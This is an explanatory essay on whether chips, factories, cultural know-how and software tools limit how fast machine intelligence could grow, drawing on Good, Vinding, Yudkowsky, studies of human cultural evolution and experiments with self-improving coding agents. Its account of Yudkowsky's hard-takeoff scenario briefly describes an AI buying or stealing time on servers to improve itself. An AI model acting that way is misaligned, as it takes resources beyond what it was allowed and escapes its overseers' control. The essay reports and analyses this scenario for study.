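# Do tools and infrastructure limit how fast machine intelligence can grow?

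## What does it mean to say that tools limit the growth of machine intelligence?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines become good enough at designing machines that each generation produces a better successor, until their abilities far exceed those of people. Many AI researchers and entrepreneurs now discuss it as a practical possibility, because AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. Critics answer that progress requires more than thinking. An AI system runs on chips, the chips come from factories, and the factories depend on power stations, mines, precision instruments and the skills of many workers. All of these take time to build up, so if the critics are right, even an extraordinarily clever machine could have to wait for them.

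### Good's argument

The mathematician Irving John Good made the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

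Good had described the same step three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, give it an education that covered its own workings, and then have it design a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before. His guess for the date was 1978.

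This argument leaves out a step, because someone has to build each machine before it can design the next. Where Good discusses hardware in his 1965 paper, he treats it as an expense and does not ask how long it would take to make. He estimated that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He remarked that a machine unwilling to design its own replacement could still improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He also gave the machine a large conventional computer and a multimillion-dollar information store, because these "would add little to the total cost".

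The argument for fast growth tacitly assumes that design ability is the scarce input, so that whoever has enough of it soon has everything else. Magnus Vinding challenges this assumption in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*. He writes that strong versions of the argument seem to treat human software engineers as by far the main obstacle to building more competent machines. Vinding doubts that they are, and argues that even if they were, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress in a world with a million times as many agents writing software.

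### The terms of the debate

In this debate, a bottleneck is an input whose scarcity holds back progress no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. For example, a bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker. A tool is anything outside a mind's own thinking that helps the mind reach its goals, such as a pocket calculator, a computer program, a laboratory or a chip factory. Infrastructure means the large, shared, slow-to-build tools that other tools depend on, such as power grids, data centres, chip factories and supply chains.

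An AI system's mind is harder to separate from its tools than a human's, because it thinks with chips made in factories, whereas a human brain grows from food. More machine thinking therefore requires more infrastructure, unless better software can get more out of the same chips.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Estimates of its length differ enormously. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff, in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches the human average, and a moderate one, in which AI passes from below human level to above it relatively quickly. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam describes a fast takeoff as a surge to superintelligence within a year, months or even days, though he doubts that one is coming soon.

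Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term and notes that people now connect it with AI systems that write code without human supervision. The older sense was narrower. A 2008 blog post quoted in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) uses "recursion" only for what happens when an AI gets the task of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. An AI that helps programmers work faster clearly improves AI research, but it may not start a loop that can run by itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, reports that observers disagree about this. Some expect full automation of AI research and a rapid acceleration, while others see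 "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

### Two meanings of intelligence

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "intelligence" that Vinding distinguishes. The first is a person's or machine's individual cognitive abilities, roughly what IQ tests try to measure. The second is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* recounts that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 70 definitions of intelligence and concluded that most of them came down to something like the second meaning, an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

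A flight to the Moon shows that what people can achieve depends on their tools and accumulated knowledge as well as their individual cognitive ability. Isaac Newton worked out the mechanics that govern such a flight in the seventeenth century, and nobody supposes that he had less cognitive ability than the engineers who landed the first crew in 1969. But Newton could not have gone, because he lacked the engineers' rocket engines, light alloys, computers, nearly three centuries of other people's results, and an industrial economy able to supply the equipment. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) draws the same lesson from humans and chimpanzees.

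The ambiguity matters for Good's argument. Good's definition concerns intellectual activities, or individual cognitive ability. Readers often conclude that such a machine would soon transform the world, but that is a claim about the ability to achieve goals. This conclusion needs the further premise that cognitive ability makes up most of what it takes to achieve goals. Vinding treats the size of that share as a central point of dispute.

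Sotala, summarising Vinding's book, sorts the things that let an agent achieve goals into five kinds of tool:

- Cognitive tools are specialised processes in the brain, such as those for recognising faces or handling language.
- Anatomical tools are parts of the body that work together with those processes. Human vocal cords make speech possible; a dog's nose does a job that no human nose can.
- Physical tools are devices in the ordinary sense.
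- Cultural tools are the languages, ideas and ways of thinking that people take over from those around them, instead of deriving everything from scratch.
- Societal tools come from the division of labour. Nobody could make a laptop alone, or even a pencil, but manufacturers, shops and delivery companies put both within easy reach.

This list uses the word "tool" very broadly. Cognitive tools are part of thinking itself, so counting them makes it true by definition that intelligence depends on tools. The thesis is substantive only for the other four kinds, which lie outside the thinking process.

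Those four also differ in how long a machine would have to wait for them. A machine can copy the written part of human culture as fast as it can transfer the data. Vinding objects, in a passage that Sotala quotes, that most of what people do in the economy is not written down anywhere. Workers learn which knobs to turn on an oil rig by trial and error, and nobody could deduce most such know-how from a few principles. Sotala found this less convincing than it would have been some years before, because unwritten know-how is largely pattern recognition, in which AI was improving quickly. Sotala expected businesses to install sensors and collect data until little of this know-how was known only to people. That reply is more convincing for know-how than for physical tools, since a machine that had learned everything about running a chip factory would still need the factory itself.

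### Three claims that people run together

The claim that tools limit the growth of machine intelligence can mean that capability depends on tools, so a mind without computers, instruments and accumulated know-how achieves little. It can also mean that building tools sets the speed of self-improvement, because each round has to wait for new chips, data centres or experimental results. Or it can mean that no system, however capable, could avoid having to build these tools. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

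Progress can depend on a tool without being slowed by it. Mathematicians have long depended on pencil and paper, but the pencil industry does not set the pace of mathematics, because pencils are cheap and plentiful. Dependence causes delay only if progress requires new tools and those tools take long to build compared with the thinking that goes into them. AI research might avoid this delay for a while. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the possibility that progress accelerates through better software alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. The software would still need chips to run on, so the existing chips would have to be enough. Eth and Davidson discuss two reasons they might not be. Researchers may need fast-growing computing power to discover better algorithms, and training each new system takes time.

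Nuclear physics makes the point about speed more exact. Yudkowsky (2013) uses it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to introduce feedback loops, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. In a nuclear pile, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1 it grows. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the pile could not sustain itself without them. With the same k but no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

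For AI, k is how much further self-improvement each improvement makes possible. In Yudkowsky's sketch, a k well below 1 produces a "fizzle", a k slightly above 1 gradually speeds up the whole economy, and a k far above 1, with quick returns, produces an explosion. The Chicago figures show that k is separate from the time each round of improvement takes, and a tool that takes years to build lengthens each round. If each round doubles an AI system's capability but takes three years because it includes building a chip factory, a tenfold gain takes about ten years. If each round takes a month, the same gain takes a little over three months.

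*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this interval, the generation time, as a pivotal but neglected parameter. It argues that capability can grow without limit as a fixed date approaches (a vertical asymptote) only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Any step in the loop that takes a fixed amount of time, such as building a factory, would rule that out, though growth could still be very fast by any ordinary standard.

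A sceptic can therefore question either the loop's strength or the building time. Naam questions the strength, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That objection is independent of the one about building time, which can itself be weaker or stronger. One commenter on Sotala's essay thought that slow manufacturing and transport would at least rule out a takeoff in minutes or days, and might stretch it over several decades, depending on how much progress relied on physical experiments.

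The claim that no system could avoid building new tools is the most vulnerable of the three, since a single workable bypass would refute it. A bypass is any way for a capable system to do without those tools. It might reason instead of experimenting, use tools that already exist, or move straight to a faster kind of manufacturing. In what Yudkowsky calls a hard takeoff, an AI system rewrites its own software or buys or steals time on existing servers. It can then reinvest its gains "without the need to build new chip factories first". By the time these gains run out, the system is clever enough to find a quicker way of making physical things. Yudkowsky also points out that the nuclear comparison is limited, because a rational agent looks for a way around an obstacle, unlike uranium bricks, which do not try to push the control rod back out.

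Yudkowsky accepts that an AI system needs tools but denies that it must wait years for them. The scenario shows that this position is consistent, but it is a story and doesn't prove anything about what is physically possible. Since Yudkowsky already agrees that intelligence needs tools, a critic has to show that the particular shortcuts fail or save too little time to matter.

### Ability and its effects on the economy

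Growth in what AI systems can do is also distinct from growth in their economic effects. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run copies of human minds and the world economy comes to double within months, although no mind is cleverer than a human one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while people and organisations change more slowly and so hold back the effects, much as clinical trials can hold back a drug that AI helped to discover. Such delays need not slow self-improvement, which can continue inside a laboratory's data centres while the drug is still in trials.

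### Who stands where

Vinding sorts writers by whether they see individual cognitive ability as by far the main bottleneck to technological progress or as one important bottleneck among many. He puts Good, Yudkowsky, Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge, Anna Salamon and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the first group, and Naam, the AI researcher François Chollet and the economist Bryan Caplan in the second. Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler fall between the groups. Both think that a single self-improving system is unlikely to set off explosive growth by itself, but that a whole economy of AI systems is quite likely to do so.

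Vinding, who proposed this classification, belongs to the many-bottlenecks camp and expects growth to continue roughly on its existing trend. He presents the two positions as ends of a spectrum and says that neither describes anyone perfectly. Good and Yudkowsky support his point, since neither imagined a mind that needed no tools. Good estimated the cost of the equipment, and Yudkowsky's AI system seeks servers and a faster way to manufacture. They disagree with the critics mostly about how long it would take to get these tools.

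## Did brains or tools give humans their power?

People who see intelligence as one bottleneck among many often appeal to human history. Human brains have not grown in the last 20,000 years, and Vinding notes that some earlier groups may have had brains 15 to 20 per cent larger than today's average. Yet human power has grown enormously over the same period, and the world economy has expanded more than tenfold since 1950 alone. They argue that because brains did not grow, this growth in power must have come from the tools, knowledge and institutions that each generation inherits and adds to. If the same holds for machines, a cleverer mind would gain little until its tools improved too.

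In a passage that Sotala quotes, Vinding extends the argument to chimpanzees, claiming that thirty humans and thirty chimpanzees, each group on its own, would "rule the Earth about equally little". Vinding argues that humans have a greater capacity to accumulate information, especially through language, but that this capacity is almost useless to one person and becomes powerful only when millions cooperate.

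Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish, much as Vinding does, individual cognitive ability from the wider ability to achieve goals, but they call only the first "intelligence" and call the second "techne", from the Greek word for craft. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. They add that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, and infer that machines would probably overtake human techne slowly. Their reasoning seems to be that a machine would pass the worst-equipped people long before it passed the best-equipped. But the delay would be long only if the machine's techne rose slowly, and differences among people don't show how fast it would rise.

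### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans are generally more intelligent than apes or have a special talent for learning from one another. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from reading and school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, and six concerned other individuals, such as following someone's gaze. If humans are generally more intelligent, the children should have done better on both kinds of task, but only on the social ones if the human advantage is a talent for absorbing culture.

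| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. The largest gap by far was in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for living in cultural groups and exchanging knowledge. But they acknowledged that humans might instead specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, since the children beat both ape species on three of the four tasks about cause and effect.

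The equal physical scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, who scored largely like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for ravens. Either all these animals reason about equally well, or the tests are too coarse to tell them apart. The children were also only two and a half, with years of brain development ahead, so their scores cannot show how an adult who grew up without culture would compare with an adult chimpanzee.

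### Explorers who starved and islanders who lost their tools

Adults with fully developed brains can still fail badly without the right culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, treat stranded explorers as a natural experiment. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and the whole crew of 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd, in *Culture*, points out that the Inuit had raised their children in the same region for at least 700 years.

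The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the local Netsilik people, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and went on to complete the passage. The comparison is imperfect, because Franklin had far more men to feed than a Netsilik camp did, and lead from tinned food may have weakened them. Still, Franklin's men had about two years to work out how to live there and failed. The winter clothing alone required caribou skins from the autumn hunt, sinew thread, and a complicated double stitch that kept water out of the boots.

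Whole communities can also lose skills. For part of the nineteenth century, the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They remembered these tools but could not make them. In the early 1860s, migrants from Baffin Island taught them how, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Boyd and colleagues blame the loss on an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the group. *Introducing the North Water* contradicts this explanation, reporting that the tools had already gone by 1817. If the earlier date is correct, the case is more striking, because the Polar Inuit went even longer without reinventing the tools.

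*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes a much longer decline in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared.

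Henrich's explanation does not require anyone to have become less clever. Suppose that N people all try to copy the most skilled person among them. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Luck and experiment scatter the results, and β measures how widely, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied. With the probability distribution that Henrich uses, the best learner differs from the original expert, on average, by

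β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

The skill improves from one generation to the next when this quantity is positive and decays when it is negative. The break-even population rises steeply with difficulty. Keeping the skill going takes about 83 learners if α is five times β, and about 1,670 if it is eight times β. A population that shrinks or becomes isolated can therefore keep its simple skills but lose its difficult ones, even though each member is as able as before.

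### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, apply the same reasoning to invention. They compare a society to a brain, with new ideas arising from connected people much as thoughts arise from connected neurons. Inventions come from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan made theirs a commercial success. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus. On this account, the rate of invention depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy one another and how much their attempts vary. "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart," Muthukrishna said in the London School of Economics press release *Our collective genius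 and why we are all getting smarter* (2016).

People can benefit from a practice without understanding why it works. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and becomes edible after long soaking and toasting. Someone who skipped part of the work might taste nothing wrong and still suffer serious harm over the years, so a clever person who trusted experience over tradition could easily do worse than one who copied others.

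Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that much of their case rests on examples, but they also cite statistics and experiments. Pacific islands with larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. In three sets of laboratory experiments, participants who could copy more people did better at sufficiently complex tasks. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* finds that toolkits grow with population among small-scale farmers and herders, though it notes that earlier tests of the idea gave conflicting results.

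Other evidence casts doubt on the benefit of larger populations. In the experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of earlier participants. The planes flew farther over successive generations when each person had one predecessor to copy, but not when each had two or four. People who worked alone improved about as much as those with one predecessor. The paper also cites a review that disputes the Tasmanian decline, arguing that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including canoes. The exact effect of population size is therefore uncertain, but this hardly affects the more basic finding from the explorers, who had plenty of intelligence and equipment but died because they lacked local knowledge.

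### Why brains mattered too

The apes studied by Herrmann and colleagues had grown up in close contact with human caretakers, but they still learned very little from demonstrations. Nobody had tried to raise them as humans, so this was not a full test of what human culture could do for an ape. Chimpanzees do have some culture of their own. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group in which several animals' explorations combined into a new technique that others then copied. But Boyd and colleagues find no convincing case of a nonhuman species gradually building up complex techniques that no individual could have learned alone. As far as anyone can tell, chimpanzees that live alongside human culture do not accumulate it, so something in the brain had to change before tools and knowledge could accumulate.

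This weakens the comparison between the two tribes of thirty. They might well start out equally powerless, but after 50,000 years only the human tribe's descendants would be likely to have cities. Comparing the tribes at a single moment misses the difference in how fast they can grow, which matters most in a debate about takeoff speed.

No one can neatly divide the credit between brains and tools in the distant past, either. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that the two evolved together. Better hunting methods and cooking supplied the calories for larger brains, and larger brains could hold more of the knowledge that made hunting and cooking possible. In their simulations, this feedback was more likely to start among ancestors who were already good at learning on their own.

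The argument from the last 20,000 years also has a logical gap. Brains hardly changed in that time, so they cannot explain why people are more powerful now, but better brains might still have made a difference. Suppose that two neighbouring fields get the same rain, and one yields twice as much because its farmer used fertiliser. More rain might still have raised both harvests. Human brains did not suddenly become much better at any point in recent history, so we cannot use that history to predict what such an improvement would do.

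### What evolution suggests about better brains

Yudkowsky bases part of his case for an intelligence explosion on how the brain itself changed during the evolution of hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives. Natural selection works slowly and without foresight, and its methods stayed essentially the same throughout this period. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, while the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only about 1.8 million. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, progress should have slowed drastically.

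Yudkowsky answers the objection that these fossils are arbitrary markers by pointing to a graph of hominid brain size over time, which he says looks straight or slightly accelerating. He also argues that if progress had become steeply harder, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader, and none has. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Large gains in intelligence therefore did not require exponentially more hardware.

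The brain's energy use supports the same conclusion. The brain consumes about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Whenever a mutation made it more efficient, it could have shrunk, kept the same abilities and used less energy. Brains grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy it required.

Competition among hominids may have come to depend more and more on brains, though, so that what looked like steady progress was the result of increasingly strong selection. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened, but argues that the mathematics of selection limits how much it can explain. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, the chance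 is 6 per cent and the spread takes about 875 generations. If later improvements had brought only tiny advantages, most would have died out and the rest would have spread too slowly to matter.

Yudkowsky then considers a mind that improves itself. Such a mind would become a better designer as it improved, whereas natural selection did not become a better designer as brains improved. He argues that if steady pressure from natural selection produced steady gains, a mind that applies its own growing ability to the task should make gains at an increasing rate.

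The weak point in the evolutionary argument is that natural selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, not scientific ability. A slightly better learner gains more in a group that has more to teach, so the steady rewards for better brains may have come partly from the growing stock of culture. If so, the fossil record cannot be used to work out how much a better mind gains when its tools stay the same. The rewards also may not have lasted. Yudkowsky himself notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution.

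In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik sees the same history as a gradual takeoff, observing that no early human was vastly more intelligent than his or her parents. Evolution's small steps added up slowly because each one took many generations, but AI developers can make small improvements much more often.

### Could the human leap happen only once?

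Critics also have a more direct objection to Yudkowsky's argument, based on culture. Humans may owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to crossing a single threshold, after which knowledge could build up from one generation to the next. Because that threshold can be crossed only once, a machine as far above humans in brainpower as humans are above chimpanzees might gain far less from its advantage than humans did.

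Yudkowsky takes this seriously, but answers that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and transfer whole skills. He also asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, if the first step into shared knowledge was the one that counted. He grants that critics could reply that going from no accumulation to 1 per cent of what is possible might be worth more than going from 1 per cent to 99. Growth records alone can hardly settle the matter, but Yudkowsky is extremely sceptical that all such thresholds are in the past.

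### What an AI system inherits

An AI model trained on human writing starts with more knowledge than thirty people without a culture would have. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's essay, pointed out that an advanced AI system could use humanity's accumulated knowledge from the beginning. So even if culture explains nearly all of human power, AI systems need not spend the many thousands of years that humanity took to build it.

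Copying also works differently for machines, because a trained model is a file and a duplicate has exactly the skills of the original. In Henrich's model, α is then zero, so no skill decays, however few copies there are. But exact copying also makes β zero, which removes the lucky variation that is the model's only source of improvement. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that among people, too much contact can reduce the variety of ideas. A million identical copies could likewise be less inventive than a million different researchers, unless their operators set them to try different things. What one copy learns on the job reaches the others only if a person or program passes it on as notes, code or new training data.

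People cannot get equipment or unwritten know-how from text alone. Franklin's ships carried a large library, but the crew still died. The Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was for but needed someone to show them how to build one.

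## How much of today's AI ability comes from its tools, and can AI build them?

Most of the tools that today's AI systems use are software, such as search engines, code editors, and programs that test other programs. Researchers can measure how much these tools help by giving a model the same test with and without them, an experiment nobody can run on human history. An AI system can also make new software tools just by writing code.

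### How a language model uses a tool

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or look up a fact by itself. Developers therefore run it inside an ordinary program, which lists the available tools in the model's input. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a search tool followed by the words to search for. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues and can request another tool.

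A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act in steps. Developers usually call the model and its scaffold together an agent.

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program loses every event on 29 February. The scaffold puts this report into the model's input. The model identifies the code that handles dates as the likely source of the fault and calls a search tool, which goes through thousands of files and returns the dozen lines that mention leap years. One contains a wrong condition, so the model writes a corrected line, which an editing tool saves. The model then calls the test runner, which shows that events on 29 February are now saved but that another test fails, because the new line treats 2100 as a leap year. The model corrects the line again, and every test passes.

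The model supplied the guess and both corrections. The search tool supplied facts about code the model had never seen, and the test runner exposed a mistake the model had missed. Memory matters more in longer jobs, because a model's input has a maximum length and the model itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. A scaffold can condense the record of earlier steps, or have the model save notes in a file and read them later.

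### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page about the test, gives two scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in April 2026. The model answered 56.8 per cent of the questions correctly by reasoning alone, and 64.7 per cent when it could search the web, run code and condense its earlier work. The testers blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it online, so looking up answers probably doesn't explain the difference.

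Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists more pairs of scores for Mythos Preview and its June 2026 successor, Mythos 5. These tests ask a model to read charts, scientific figures or computer screens. The tool was Python, which a model can use, for example, to crop and enlarge part of an image.

| Test | Mythos Preview, no tools | Mythos Preview, with tools | Mythos 5, no tools | Mythos 5, with tools |
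|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQAPro (charts) | 71.2% | 73.6% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| ChartMuseum (charts) | 80.7% | 92.2% | 85.9% | 93.2% |
| LAB-Bench FigQA (scientific figures) | 82.4% | 89.3% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (computer screens) | 79.3% | 93.0% | 87.3% | 90.7% |

Mowshowitz labels the ChartQAPro pair the other way round, but only the order shown here fits the accompanying remark that Mythos 5 improved mainly on the tests without tools.

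On all four tests, Mythos Preview with Python beat the newer Mythos 5 without it, so Python raised scores more than the upgrade did. But Python added less to Mythos 5. On ScreenSpot-Pro, its contribution fell from 13.7 percentage points to 3.4. This is partly because high scores leave little room for improvement, but Python also removed a smaller share of the errors on that test, about a quarter for Mythos 5 compared with about two-thirds for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 could apparently do some of the work unaided that Mythos Preview needed Python for.

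The gap between scores with and without tools appears much larger on another test, GDP.pdf, which consists of 100 tasks based on real documents. Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, passed 29.8 per cent of them, without tools according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*. Mowshowitz reports scores of 72.7 per cent with an internal scaffold and 87.6 per cent with Python. The scores may not be comparable, however, because the lowest counts only strict passes and the higher ones may have been scored more leniently.

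Even a model's score "without tools" depends in part on the tools used to train it. Developers train models partly by having programs check their answers and rewarding the correct ones, and a model can later solve similar problems without those programs. For other tasks, comparing scores with and without tools hardly makes sense. For example, a model without tools could not see the calendar program's code.

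### Did tools cause the recent acceleration?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI looked for signs that models have been improving faster. For each of four measures, it fitted eight possible curves to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results.

Three of the measures had accelerated: an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematical ability, and the "time horizon" calculated by the independent evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Across the three, one straight line for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, fit best. Reasoning models brought a jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

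The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. In this test, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with no external tools and five attempts to submit code that works.

The steady trend on WeirdML V2 does not establish that better use of tools caused the acceleration elsewhere. Epoch AI suggests the trend may be steady because developers have not focused their recent training on such restrictive conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace reliably. Developers changed several other things in the same few months, including how much computing power a model uses for each answer. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers and laboratories have worked hardest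 to improve.

To isolate the effect of tools, someone would have to run WeirdML with and without them on several generations of models. Progress without tools has still been fast. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5 took the lead on WeirdML in June 2026 with 87.8 per cent.

### An agent that edits its own scaffold

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with trial and error. They began with a deliberately simple coding agent that had two tools. One ran commands on the computer, and the other could only display or replace whole files.

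Their system then repeated four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few descendants.
2. The chosen agent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

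After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language models inside the agents never changed, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. The new features were fairly ordinary ones that let agents display selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, and attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best result.

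Luck can inflate such results, because the agent with the highest score on a noisy test has usually been lucky as well as good. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, which is still a large gain from 14.2 per cent.

The improved scaffold also helped other models on SWE-bench, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. With the simple scaffold, these two models and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search had all scored between 19 and 23 per cent, so poor tools had hidden large differences in the models' abilities. On charts, tools added less to the stronger model, but on SWE-bench the better scaffold added most to the newest of the three. This is probably because a chart is already in the model's input, while a large program is not, and even an excellent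 programmer needs a way to find and change the right line.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether improved agents were better at making further improvements. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the modifications and was never modified itself. Its descendants improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. Agents that had become better at coding were evidently also better at improving agents, which is a small instance of recursive self-improvement.

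In this loop, the researchers supplied the tests and fixed the rules for choosing parents, and the agents could not retrain the language models. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced an agent that roughly matched the best open-source agent designed by people, but fell short of the best commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving the agent.

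Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search using the performance of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a job. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which even the procedure for making changes can be changed.

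Companies also use AI to help build the scaffolds they sell. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports signs of this at OpenAI, which makes the coding scaffold Codex. Codex contributors merged code representing very high effort on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later.

### Evolving faster programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve a user's program. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores solutions. The models propose changes to the code, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. The best versions go into a database from which the models draw their next starting points. This cycle can repeat many times without a person reading any of the code.

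Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several improvements to the company's own computing:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- An important calculation in Gemini, Google's family of language models, runs 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.
- FlashAttention, a piece of code used in many language models, runs up to 32.5 per cent faster.
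- A simplified arithmetic circuit went into the design of a forthcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip.

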